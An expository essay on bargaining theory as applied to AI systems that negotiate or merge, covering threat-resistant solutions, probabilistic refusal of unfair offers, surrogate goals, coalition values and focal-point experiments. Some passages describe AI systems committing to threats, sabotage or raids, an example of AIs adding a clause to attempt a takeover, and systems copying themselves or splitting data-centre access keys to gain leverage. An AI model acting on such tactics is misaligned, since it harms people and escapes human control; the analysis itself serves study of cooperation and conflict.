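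Schelling's letters may be a good model of how AI systems come to make conflicting commitments. A developer who trains a system never to accept less than 70% of a joint gain has committed it before knowing which systems it will bargain with, and another developer may have done the same. A cautious system could check for the other's commitments before making its own, but it would then lose to one that had already committed. Schelling observed that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it. If two systems both sought this advantage, each would be bound to its own demand before learning of the other's.

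## Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

Under the coco value and the other rules that let the parties choose their threats, a party can gain by inventing new ways to hurt the other side, as the second hot-dog vendor did by threatening to give away hot dogs. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* shows that if one party has an option that it doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500. Systems that expected to merge would therefore have another reason to develop ways to hurt each other beforehand.

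Diffractor blames the rewarding of threats on Kalai and Kalai's axiom that an extra strategy never leaves a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off. Similarly, it can make sense to pay off a party that bad luck has locked into doing harm, but paying one that could have done something else gives others a reason to arm themselves.

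A commenter on Diffractor's previous post doubted that the theory needed fixing and thought that people dislike it because of empathy and morality. The theory already accounts for empathy, which is part of a person's utility function. Morality reflects a bargain that people have already struck, and imagining threats feels like breaking it. Neither shows that the theory is wrong about ideal bargainers. But two AI systems that meet for the first time may have no earlier bargain to protect them, so they have more reason than people do to look for a rule that doesn't reward weapons.

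### A fallback that neither side would want to change

Diffractor's first proposal requires the disagreement point to be a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which neither party could do better by departing from its own part. The parties may coordinate the plan with a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. They then maximize their total payoff and split the surplus equally.

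Giving away hot dogs loses vendor 2 money wherever vendor 1 goes, so it is never part of an equilibrium. The deal therefore stays at $440 and $240. In the running example, requiring fallbacks to be equilibria also excludes System B's raid, and System A's goal keeps its 76.8% of the resources. If talks sometimes failed, a party would regret having chosen a threat but not an equilibrium fallback.

Many games have several correlated equilibria. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, so the parties would first have to bargain over which equilibrium to use as the fallback. One commenter also objected that an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance could choose "go straight if the talks fail", and should if this gets it a better deal.

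The same commenter pointed out that agents could change their preferences before bargaining. Suppose that Alice can do nothing but pay Bob. Bob has one plan that is worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, and another that is worth $30 to him and $40 to her. Switching to the second plan creates a surplus of $29, and splitting it equally leaves Bob with $55.50 and Alice with $14.50. Now suppose Bob finds a version of the first plan that is worth one cent more to him but costs Alice $100. He would sincerely choose this version if they didn't reach a deal. Splitting the new surplus equally leaves Bob with about $105.50 and Alice with a loss of about $35.50. Bob could therefore gain about $50 by changing his preferences so that harming Alice is worth one cent to him.

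### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), avoids this jump. When Alice's only option is to pay Bob, she offers him just enough to make him switch, which is $11 and perhaps a cent more. Bob ends up with $41, the most he could get without her help, and Alice gets $29. The harmful version of his plan raises what she pays him by only one cent.

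Diffractor proves that no other split meets five requirements in this one-sided case. Each party must get at least what it can guarantee itself, and the parties must not waste any gains. Duplicate options must change nothing, and extra options must not hurt Bob. Giving Bob buttons that do nothing except destroy his own or Alice's utility must not change the outcome.

1. Give Bob a special button that pays him $41 and Alice $29, and leave him only those other plans that are worth at least $29 to Alice. Alice can guarantee herself $29 by refusing to pay, and Bob can guarantee himself $41 by pressing the button. The most they can have together is $70, so they get exactly these amounts.
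2. Add the buttons that destroy utility. By assumption, nothing changes.
3. Add the rest of Bob's plans. None is worth more than $41 to him, and all are worth less than $29 to Alice. He could already produce the same results by pressing the special button and then destroying some utility, so these plans are duplicates and nothing changes.
4. Take all the buttons away. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than $41, but his favourite plan still guarantees him that much. Alice gets the other $29.

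When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages the outcomes of two imaginary games. In each, one party has the initiative. It commits to an action, assumes the other will act in its own interest, and compensates the other just enough to choose the response that maximizes their combined payoff. The other party then proposes the best joint plan, gives the first party what it could have obtained this way, and keeps the rest.

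If vendor 1 has the initiative, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would then earn $100 at the beach and $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 has the initiative, it goes to the beach and pays vendor 1 $60 to go to the airport, keeping $140. Vendor 1 then suggests that they swap places, which still leaves vendor 2 with $140 and gives vendor 1 $540.

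| | Vendor 1 gets | Vendor 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 has the initiative | $580 | $100 |
| Vendor 2 has the initiative | $540 | $140 |
| ROSE value (the average) | $560 | $120 |
| Coco value | $440 | $240 |

Suppose vendor 2 could also wipe out $200 of vendor 1's daily takings at no cost to itself. Under the coco value, this ability would be worth $100 a day to vendor 2. Under the ROSE value, it would be worth nothing, because using it would lower the joint total and vendor 1's best alternative by the same $200, so vendor 2 couldn't extract any more than before. The free hot dogs don't help vendor 2 under the ROSE value either.

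But the ROSE value halves vendor 2's income even if it has made no threats. Vendor 2 earns only $20 a day more at the beach than at the airport, but its presence at the beach costs vendor 1 $300 a day. The ROSE value compensates vendor 2 mostly for the $20. A commenter raised the same problem using the example of a baker who has already baked some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The customer would owe him one cent. To cover $1 of ingredients, the baker would have to agree on a price with her before baking. If she had only a 50% chance of wanting the bread, she could promise to pay him $2.02 if she wanted it. Likewise, a system that had built something useful only to its partner would get almost nothing for it unless they had agreed on terms beforehand.

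The ROSE value can also serve as a bargaining solution. Nash's rule equalizes the two systems' weighted gains above the disagreement point, while a ROSE point equalizes their weighted concessions, or how far each falls short of its best attainable outcome. The disagreement point then matters only if it limits what one side can demand before the other walks away.

Suppose two systems can reach utilities of (10, 4), (8, 8) and (4, 10), or any lottery over them. With a disagreement point of (4, 0), Nash's rule picks (8, 8). If the second system's disagreement utility dropped to −10, Nash's rule would pick (10, 4), but (8, 8) would still be a ROSE point. However, (8.5, 7) and (7, 8.5) are ROSE points too. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which ROSE point to choose, and repeating this until the remaining differences are tiny. Harsanyi made the same suggestion for his own solution.

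For A and B, the disagreement point does limit demands, so threats still work.

| Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share under Nash | A's share at the ROSE point | A's weight at the ROSE point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat (0.4, 0.1) | 76.8% | 72.7% | 0.489 |
| B commits to the raid (0.1, 0.05) | 68.1% | 59.8% | 0.441 |
| B commits to destroying everything (0, 0) | 66.7% | 55.6% | 0.429 |

The raid lowers the smallest share of the resources that A would accept for its goal from 40% to 10%, so B can ask for far more. B's threat moves the ROSE point by 13 percentage points and Nash's outcome by only 9.

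Diffractor acknowledges this weakness. The proof about buttons covers harm that a party can inflict whatever the other does, but the raid would happen only if A refused a deal. ROSE still rewards such conditional threats, although Diffractor argues that the reward is proportional to what the threatener gains rather than to how much harm it threatens. Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both sides as a coin toss whose winner gets its favourite outcome. Diffractor later reported a candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said a lot of work remained.

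### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Neither of these rules protects a system whose partner won't adopt it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a policy that a system can follow alone. *Ultimatum Game* explains it with the experiment in which one person proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

Suppose two parties are splitting $10. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder always accepted, proposers who knew this would always offer less than $5. If it always refused, two parties with slightly different ideas of fairness would end up with nothing. Yudkowsky's responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it gains nothing by offering less than $5. At an acceptance rate of 83%, the proposer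 expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The responder accepts an offer of $1, which leaves the proposer $9, with a probability just under 5/9.

In general, the probability of accepting an offer is slightly less than the other side's fair gain divided by the gain it demands. Both gains are on the other side's utility scale, so the policy doesn't require comparing the two systems' utilities. It does require knowing the other side's utility function and its alternatives, because a buyer whose offer is refused may make the same offer to another seller.

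The policy can block a merger between two honest systems that disagree only slightly about what is fair. Suppose B thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is fair, while A proposes Nash's split. If both get nothing without a merger, A's fair gain by B's standard is 0.618, but A is asking for 0.667. Under the policy, B should refuse the merger slightly more than 7% of the time.

In Yudkowsky's earlier version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, each side lists outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself but also increasingly bad for the other side, and they settle, without using chance, where the lists cross. If one side thinks (12, 12) is fair, the other thinks (11, 13) is fair and they would get (8, 8) without a deal, they might settle on (10, 11). Each side gets less than it would have by accepting the other's idea of fairness. *Cooperative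 Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each side a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks a 6–4 split is fair and B thinks 5–5 is, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so they waste 1 unit, compared with an average of 1.67 under random refusals. But A would get 5 whatever it thought B deserved, so, as a commenter pointed out, an agent with even a slight taste for harming others could reduce its partner's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, A loses a little for every unfair demand.

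The same policy works against threats. Suppose B has committed to the raid unless A accepts the 68.1% split, while A considers 76.8% fair. B would get 0.565 if A gave in and 0.05 if the raid went ahead. If A gives in just under 84% of the time, B expects slightly less than 0.482, its utility under the fair deal. If B knew this beforehand, it wouldn't make the threat. If B made it anyway, the raid would happen about one time in six.

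### Making executed threats less harmful

Threats might matter a great deal even if they are rarely carried out. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether groups with different values could trade their way to a very good future. They think such trade is a serious source of hope, but that threats could undermine it. Some moral views give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, and some bad outcomes may take fewer resources to produce. If a unit of resources could create 100 times as much bad as good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would cancel the value created by the other 99%.

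Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. They aren't sure that a legal ban on such threats would be stable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could end up "worse than nothing" if nobody prevents threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and their argument is stronger on how much is at stake than on how likely the harm is.

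Surrogate goals are one way to make executed threats less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent gives itself, or its successor, a new goal that the original agent does not care about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. It cares slightly more about this goal than about its real ones, so a threatener does better by threatening to make the sphere. The agent gives in as often as before, and if it refuses, the threatener makes a harmless sphere.

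In the raid example, A refuses B's demand about 16% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, A's utility then falls to 0.1, and its expected utility overall is 0.588. If B attacked a surrogate goal instead, by making the sphere, A would keep its original fallback of 0.4 and its expected utility would be 0.636. B would do as well as before if making the sphere reduced its utility as much as the raid does, and better if it reduced it less.

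Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea as a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives another example. Two AIs are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the clash would set off a doomsday device. Each could add a clause committing it to attempt a takeover without the device if their demands conflict and the other AI has the same clause. The clause leaves both demands unchanged and doesn't require the AIs to agree on a fair split.

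Each agent must still prefer to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, all players prefer to be willing to renegotiate. They also showed that optimal play guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the example with utilities of (10, 4), (8, 8) and (4, 10), that floor is 4 for each system. For A and B it is 0, since giving everything to the other system's goal is also efficient.

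If conflict does less damage, agents may demand more, just as insurance can encourage carelessness. Others might therefore refuse to take part unless they are confident that this won't happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two possible tests. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The stronger one also requires that expecting the other side to take part doesn't change the agent's demands. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, while it still has something to lose from inflated demands. A developer could accidentally rule them out, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, if a war then left no one to approve the change.

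### Each system's interest, or everyone's

Once B has committed to the raid, A does worse by refusing some of the time than by giving in. Refusal helps A only if B might learn of the policy before committing. If B does learn of it in time, B doesn't make the threat and A keeps its fair share, with a utility of 0.768. The next table shows how likely B must be to learn of the policy in time for refusal to beat always giving in. The second row uses the harsher demand that B could make after committing to the raid, which leaves A's goal 11% of the resources.

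| Share that B's demand leaves A's goal | A's utility if it always gives in | A's expected utility if it sometimes refuses | Chance of deterring B that makes refusal worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.1% | 0.681 | 0.588 | 52% |
| 11% | 0.110 | 0.105 | 1% |

Resisting a moderate threat is worthwhile for A only if the chance that B will look before it commits is above 52%. A surrogate goal lowers this threshold to 34%, because the raids that still happen do less damage. A loses almost nothing by resisting a very greedy threat, because giving in would leave it with little more than the raid would.

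If B commits without looking, A bears the loss from refusing, and because A and B merge only once, the refusal can benefit only systems that B or others like it might threaten later. Responders who give in can also expose others to low offers. *Ultimatum Game* considers responders who accept $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, so proposers expect $4.90 from that offer. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, offering everyone $3 earns proposers more on average than offering a fair $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to protect themselves. In one experiment that the article cites, people did refuse more often than Yudkowsky's policy would, accepting offers of $3 only 45% of the time rather than just under 71%.

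Two systems that refuse to give in to threats can still end up fighting, because each may see the other's refusal as a threat. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight and says that she ignores threats is making a threat herself, and she will crash into a second driver with the same policy. Yudkowsky's policy avoids most of these crashes by giving in some of the time, but both drivers still need a similar idea of the fair outcome.

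## Mergers of three or more systems

Dai expected whole societies of AIs to merge until one agent remained, but the rules so far come from two-party bargaining. In a larger group, some members can make a deal among themselves and leave the others out.

Nash's rule extends easily to three or more systems by picking the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains. Rasmusen notes that the axioms carry over to any number of players and give n identical players 1/n each, but that no model of the negotiation has become standard for more than two. The extended rule uses only what each system gets if nobody agrees to anything. It leaves out what some of the systems could get by agreeing without the others, which can be a serious omission.

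Suppose one system owns the only smelter, and two others each own enough ore to run it at full capacity. The smelter and one ore supply make 100 tonnes of steel, and the second ore supply adds nothing. No system can make steel alone, and all three value every tonne equally. Nash's rule gives each system 33.3 tonnes. The smelter system would refuse, because it could offer either ore system 40 tonnes and keep 60.

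### Averaging over the orders of joining

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that takes such side deals into account. If the systems join the group one at a time, each adds some amount to what the group can produce. A system's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | Smelter adds | First ore system adds | Second ore system adds |
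|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter, first ore, second ore | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Smelter, second ore, first ore | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First ore, smelter, second ore | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First ore, second ore, smelter | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ore, smelter, first ore | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ore, first ore, smelter | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the entire gain, treats interchangeable members alike, gives nothing to a member who contributes nothing, and gives each member the sum of its shares when two separate games are added together. Negotiation can also produce this division. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and value* (1996) describes a procedure in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division that takes effect only if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, the group either tries again or, with some probability, continues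 without the proposer. The result is the Shapley value if the members can pay each other, and the Nash bargaining solution if they can achieve nothing without unanimous agreement.

### Every camp against the rest

Shapley's method requires the amount each group of systems could get without the others. Originally, this was the amount the group could guarantee itself even if the others tried to minimize it, however much they lost by doing so. Suppose the second ore system could wreck the smelter by using up 40 tonnes of steel that it has stored elsewhere. The smelter system and the first ore system could then guarantee themselves nothing together, and the Shapley value would be 50 tonnes for the smelter system, 0 for the first ore system and 50 for the second. These values would be the same whether wrecking the smelter used up one tonne or a thousand.

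Shapley recognized this difficulty, and in 1963 Harsanyi proposed a remedy that extends Nash's threat game. He considered every way of dividing the group into two opposing camps. Each camp commits to the joint plan that maximizes its total payoff minus the other camp's. The plans are never carried out, but the payoffs they would produce determine each member's share.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, reduced Harsanyi's method to a short formula for players who can pay each other. For each camp size, the formula averages the leads of all the camps that include a given system, then averages those results across sizes to get the system's share. The whole group counts as a camp with no opponent. Without sabotage, the smelter system alone has a lead of 0, because neither side can make steel. With either ore system it leads by 100, and the whole group has 100, so the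 smelter system's share is (0 + 100 + 100)/3, or 66.7.

The threat of sabotage changes one fight, the second ore system's against the other two. It would trail by 100 without sabotage, but by only 40 if it wrecks the smelter.

| | Smelter system | First ore system | Second ore system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage possible | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Sabotage possible, Shapley's original method | 50 | 0 | 50 |
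| Sabotage possible, Harsanyi's method | 56.7 | 6.7 | 36.7 |

The saboteur still gains 20 tonnes, half of them from a system it never threatened directly. *Modeling Strategic Threats* (Sakurai, 1990) reports an experiment in which Harsanyi's method of measuring what groups can get described the outcomes significantly better than the original method.

If the systems have no resource that they all value linearly, Harsanyi's solution uses weights to put their utilities on a common scale, as in the two-party case. The same weights must apply to the final agreement and to every hypothetical fight. There are three such fights among three systems and 511 among ten.

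### Alternatives as limits

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) proposes a solution that maximizes the product of gains above each individual's disagreement payoff, but considers only outcomes that no subgroup would walk away from. A subgroup's alternative therefore works like an outside option in Rubinstein's model. It has no effect unless every member of the subgroup prefers it to the proposed outcome.

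When a subgroup threatens to leave, it can propose only a division that its members would agree to under the same rule. Vohra and Ray prove that when payoffs are transferable and bargaining power is equal, only equal divisions need checking. The smelter system and either ore system could leave and take 50 tonnes each. To prevent this, the smelter system must get at least 50, because the only alternative, giving both ore systems 50, would leave it with nothing. Among the divisions that pass this test, the product is largest when the smelter system gets 50 and each ore system gets 25.

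The next table varies how much steel the smelter can make from one ore supply, while the whole group always makes 100 tonnes. The last column uses a stricter test, in which a subgroup may threaten any division it could produce on its own. The outcomes that pass this test form the core, and Compte and Jehiel (2010) proposed choosing the outcome in the core that maximizes the product.

| Steel from the smelter and one ore supply | Smelter system's share: Shapley and Harsanyi | Smelter system's share: Vohra and Ray | Smelter system's share: largest product in the core |
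|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 50 | 100 |

Under the Shapley value, every extra tonne that a pair could make alone raises the smelter system's share. Under Vohra and Ray's rule, the first 66.7 tonnes make no difference, because an equal three-way split already gives the pair as much as it could get by leaving. The core is harshest on the two ore systems, because they underbid each other until they have nothing.

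Vohra and Ray's case for treating subgroups' alternatives as limits, rather than subtracting them, depends on a new axiom. If two proposals tie, the axiom requires some way of scaling up each player's payoff, by the same percentage in both proposals, that keeps the first proposal among the chosen outcomes while the threats stay the same. Vohra and Ray consider this axiom natural and weak, but they also construct a rule that satisfies all their other axioms and subtracts the subgroups' alternatives. A strong system that preferred subtraction could therefore reject the new axiom.

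Vohra and Ray's rule always allows a full merger if the systems can pay each other, their relative bargaining power is the same in every subgroup, and combining two separate groups never reduces their total. The core doesn't guarantee this. If any two of three identical systems could make 80 tonnes and all three together could make 100, every division of the 100 tonnes would give some pair less than 80, so the core is empty. Vohra and Ray's rule gives two of the systems 40 tonnes each and the third 20, but it doesn't determine which system gets 20.

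The guarantee disappears if a merger affects those outside it. In one example, three identical countries can reduce pollution together, and each gets 3.46 if all cooperate. A country that stays out while the other two cooperate gets 3.50, and the other two get 2.89 each, which is still better than the 2.67 each would get if nobody cooperated. Any country can therefore leave and expect the others to carry on, so the three-way agreement fails. An AI system might likewise stay out of a merger that ended a costly conflict among its neighbours. By contrast, a cartel of three identical firms holds together because the other two would split up if one left.

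### Merging in stages

Suppose System A, System B and a new System C must all agree before any of them can use the stock of resources. C values every unit equally, as A does, and all three get 0 without a deal. If they bargain together under Nash's rule, A's goal gets 40% of the resources, B's 20% and C's 40%.

If A and B instead merge before they know about C, they build a successor with the weights 0.464 and 0.536. For any amount it receives, this successor gives B's goal the first third of a unit and A's goal whatever is left. When it bargains with C under Nash's rule, the successor gets a third and C gets two thirds. B's goal therefore still gets its full third, and A's goal gets nothing.

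A and B could do better by taking C into account when they choose their weights. The best weights under Nash's rule would be 0.6 and 0.4, but A and B would each still get less than if all three systems had bargained together.

| Arrangement | A's resource share | B's resource share | C's resource share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bargain together | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| A and B merge first, not expecting C | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
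| A and B merge first, expecting C | 33.3% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| A and B merge first, expecting C, and their gain counts twice | 44.4% | 16.7% | 38.9% |

Two effects hurt A in the second row. Fixed weights make A insure B against bad news, including the arrival of another claimant. The successor also contributes only one factor to the product of gains, whereas A and B would have contributed two. The paper *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* finds that forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where everyone's consent is needed. Harsanyi pointed out the problem in 1977.

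One explanation is that merging reduces several "rights to talk" to one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models a negotiation in which a coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the vote is proportional to its size, so its members keep their rights. In the last row of the table, which applies a similar idea to A and B, they get slightly more in total than in three-way talks, but B's share is lower.

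Systems can gain by merging before the rest when the group doesn't need every member. In the smelter example, Shapley's rule gives the two ore systems 33.3 tonnes in total if they bargain separately. If they merge first, they get 50, because the smelter system can no longer make them compete. If the smelter system instead merges with one ore system first, the pair gets 100 tonnes rather than 83.3, because it can make all the steel without the third system. If the two partners split the extra equally, the smelter system gets 75 and the ore system 25. Each ore system therefore gets 25 tonnes with either partner, but nothing if the other two merge without it. The smelter system gets 75 if it merges first but 50 if the ore systems do, so all three have a reason to merge quickly.

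Segal (2003) shows that under random-order rules such as the Shapley value, two players gain from merging if the presence of other players reduces their complementarity, and lose if it increases it. Complementarity is how much more the two produce together than the sum of what each produces alone. For three systems under the Shapley value, the pair's gain is one sixth of the reduction. The two ore systems have no complementarity when they are alone. With the smelter present, each adds 100 tonnes by itself and the two together also add 100, so their complementarity is −100 and they gain 16.7 tonnes by merging. If the third system doesn't change the first two's complementarity, the order of merging doesn't matter.

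The order of merging also matters less under Vohra and Ray's rule. The smelter system gets 50 tonnes whoever merges first. The ore systems get 25 each if they merge with each other first, but if one of them merges with the smelter system first, it gets 50 and the other gets nothing.

Two systems may also gain by merging if they face different opponents. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider two cable operators, each negotiating with its own local broadcaster. After a merger, the combined operator can count on one deal while it bargains over the other, and its members share the risk of a breakdown. Both effects can make it bolder. Chae and Heidhues caution that a coalition's behaviour can't in general be described by a utility function, but this is less of a problem for a merged AI system built to maximize one.

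People don't always follow these incentives. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third separately or as a joint venture. Theory predicted separate bargaining, but many pairs bargained jointly. Bargaining jointly didn't significantly change their own payoffs, but it reduced the third player's.

### Copies as parties

Under Nash's rule, splitting into copies has the opposite effect to merging, and A's goal gets 80% of the resources if A arrives as two copies. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule resists splitting only if each copy's gain is the whole gain of their common goal. According to the review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, the rule loses this resistance if the copies can divide the gain between them in any way. If each copy of A counts only the resources assigned to it, the rule equalizes three gains instead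 of two, and A's goal gets 82.8% in total instead of 61.8%. This makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule easier to exploit than Nash's.

Giving larger coalitions more chances to propose has the same weakness. In Vidal-Puga's example, two players must both agree to share one unit, so each expects half. A third player who contributes nothing then joins the second. The first player's share falls to 4/12, and the coalition gets 8/12, including 1/12 for the third player. Vidal-Puga defends this by comparing the coalition to a negotiator who has to check any deal with a spouse. But an AI system could gain the same advantage by forming a coalition with an idle copy of itself, which takes almost no compute to run.

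The Shapley value gives idle copies nothing, because they add nothing whatever order the parties join in. But a system could make its copies necessary. If one of two merging systems split the access key to its data centres between two copies, both would have to approve any deal. The merger would then have three essential parties, and the copies would together receive two thirds of the gains.

Copying can also fail if the copies compete. Suppose the first ore system splits into two copies that bargain separately, each with enough ore to feed the smelter. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that an official who can license only one of n equally profitable projects gets n/(n + 1) of the profit. The smelter system is in the same position, and the split raises n from two to three, so its share would rise from 66.7 to 75 tonnes. The two copies would get 8.3 tonnes each, which together equals the first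 ore system's original share, and the second ore system would lose half its share.

Fixing each system's exponent in Nash's unequal rule would remove the incentives both to split and to avoid merging. Copies would divide their original's exponent between them, and a successor would inherit the sum of its predecessors' exponents. Two copies of A with half its exponent each would still get 66.7% between them. But Kalai showed that unequal exponents are equivalent to replicated players, so fixing them amounts to agreeing on how many players each system counts as. The systems would have to decide which copies existed as separate parties on some past date, and any system that foresaw the date would have a reason to copy itself before then. Basing exponents on something harder to duplicate, such as computing hardware, would avoid this problem but give more bargaining power to systems that already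 control more resources.

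## Fairness conventions and focal points

A rule for dividing the gains from a merger settles the division only if every system accepts it, and each system would prefer the rule that favours it. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggests that bargainers can agree without any rule being the right one, by settling on a focal point, an outcome that each expects the others to expect.

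Two parties usually have many possible agreements that both prefer to no agreement. In any of these, at least one party would have settled for less to keep the talks from failing, and the other often knows this. Either party could therefore have done better by insisting on more, but neither has an obvious point at which to insist. What each will accept depends on what it expects the other to accept, which depends on what the other expects of it. Schelling concluded that the outcome must be a focal point, "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, adds that even fully informed bargainers face this problem, because they still have to coordinate their expectations.

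*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts an example of Schelling's in which two army commanders each decide where to stop advancing without talking to each other. The obvious place may be a river, and both stop there even if it leaves one of them with much less land, because each expects the other to treat it as the boundary. Schelling thought such focal points also matter when the parties can talk. If the talks have a deadline, there is a last moment when neither side can answer the other, and both are then in the commanders' position.

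In Fearon's model of war, power sets only the limits of a deal, and Schelling's argument helps explain which deal within those limits the sides choose. In the earlier example, where A has a 0.7 chance of winning, A's share could lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.85. A would reject an equal division under any convention, because 0.5 is below this range. But a convention of dividing by the odds would give A 0.7, one of splitting the savings from avoiding war equally would give it 0.725, and one of using round fractions might give it three quarters. If war cost each side a tenth as much, the range would run only from 0.69 to 0.715, and the choice of convention would hardly matter.

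### Equal chances or equal money

Experiments with people show which focal points bargainers use. To compare the results with Nash's rule, an experimenter needs to know the bargainers' utilities. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf solved this problem in 1979 by having pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If the players didn't agree in time, neither won anything.

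When players bargain over lottery tickets, each player either wins a prize or doesn't, so attitudes to risk don't matter and a player's utility is their share of the tickets. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both divide the tickets equally. Changing the size of one player's prize only changes the units of that player's utility, so it can't affect the division under any scale-invariant rule.

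The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals over lottery tickets, which determined each player's chance of winning a prize. In one game, player 1 could win $1.25 and player 2 could win $3.75. Roth and Malouf (1982) report in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that when each player knew only their own prize, the average shares differed by less than three tickets. When both players knew both prizes, player 1 got about 35 more tickets than player 2 on average, but would have needed 50 more for their expected winnings to be equal. Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that the agreements clustered around two divisions, one with equal chances and one with equal expected money.

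An earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975) gave even clearer results. Ten pairs sat face to face and divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs split the chips 40 to 20, giving both players 40 cents. Nash's rule would have given each player 30 chips. Ten other pairs divided a dollar, but one player could take at most 60 cents. All ten split it equally, as Nash's independence axiom requires, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given the restricted player only 37.5 cents. The results contradicted Nash's scale invariance axiom but supported his more controversial independence axiom.

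People bargain differently over money than over other units. In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan expressed the prizes in chips and told players how many chips their opponents could win, but not what those chips were worth. A player who could win fewer chips could have argued for extra lottery tickets, just as a player with a smaller money prize could. But the players divided the tickets about equally, however many chips each could win. Roth's explanation is that a bargaining position works only if both sides see it as credible.

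Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested which player's knowledge of the prizes affected bargaining. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. They varied who knew both prizes, and whether both players knew who had this information. The next table combines Roth's account of the agreements with the disagreement rates in the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*.

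| Who knows both prizes | Tickets for the $20 player in typical agreements | Disagreements when both know who knows what | Disagreements when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50 or 20 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 50 or 20 | 17% | 26% |

The 20–80 division, which equalizes expected money, became a focal point only when the $5 player knew both prizes. In the last column, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but more of their negotiations ended without agreement, and the two effects cancelled out.

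When only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Many $5 players suspected they were getting an unfair deal, but most still accepted half the tickets. Crawford argues that people who were simply trying to be fair wouldn't have hidden this information. He thinks the players used ideas of fairness to coordinate, and settled on the most relevant kind of equality their shared knowledge allowed.

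Cues that have nothing to do with fairness are less effective. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people had to choose the same option without communicating. When both got $5 for matching, 76% chose the option labelled X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. When one option paid the first player $5.10 and the second $5, and the other option reversed these amounts, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. In another experiment, players claimed disks on a screen, some of which were closer to one player than the other. The American Economic Association reports that many pairs ignored this cue and got into a standoff over the most valuable disk.

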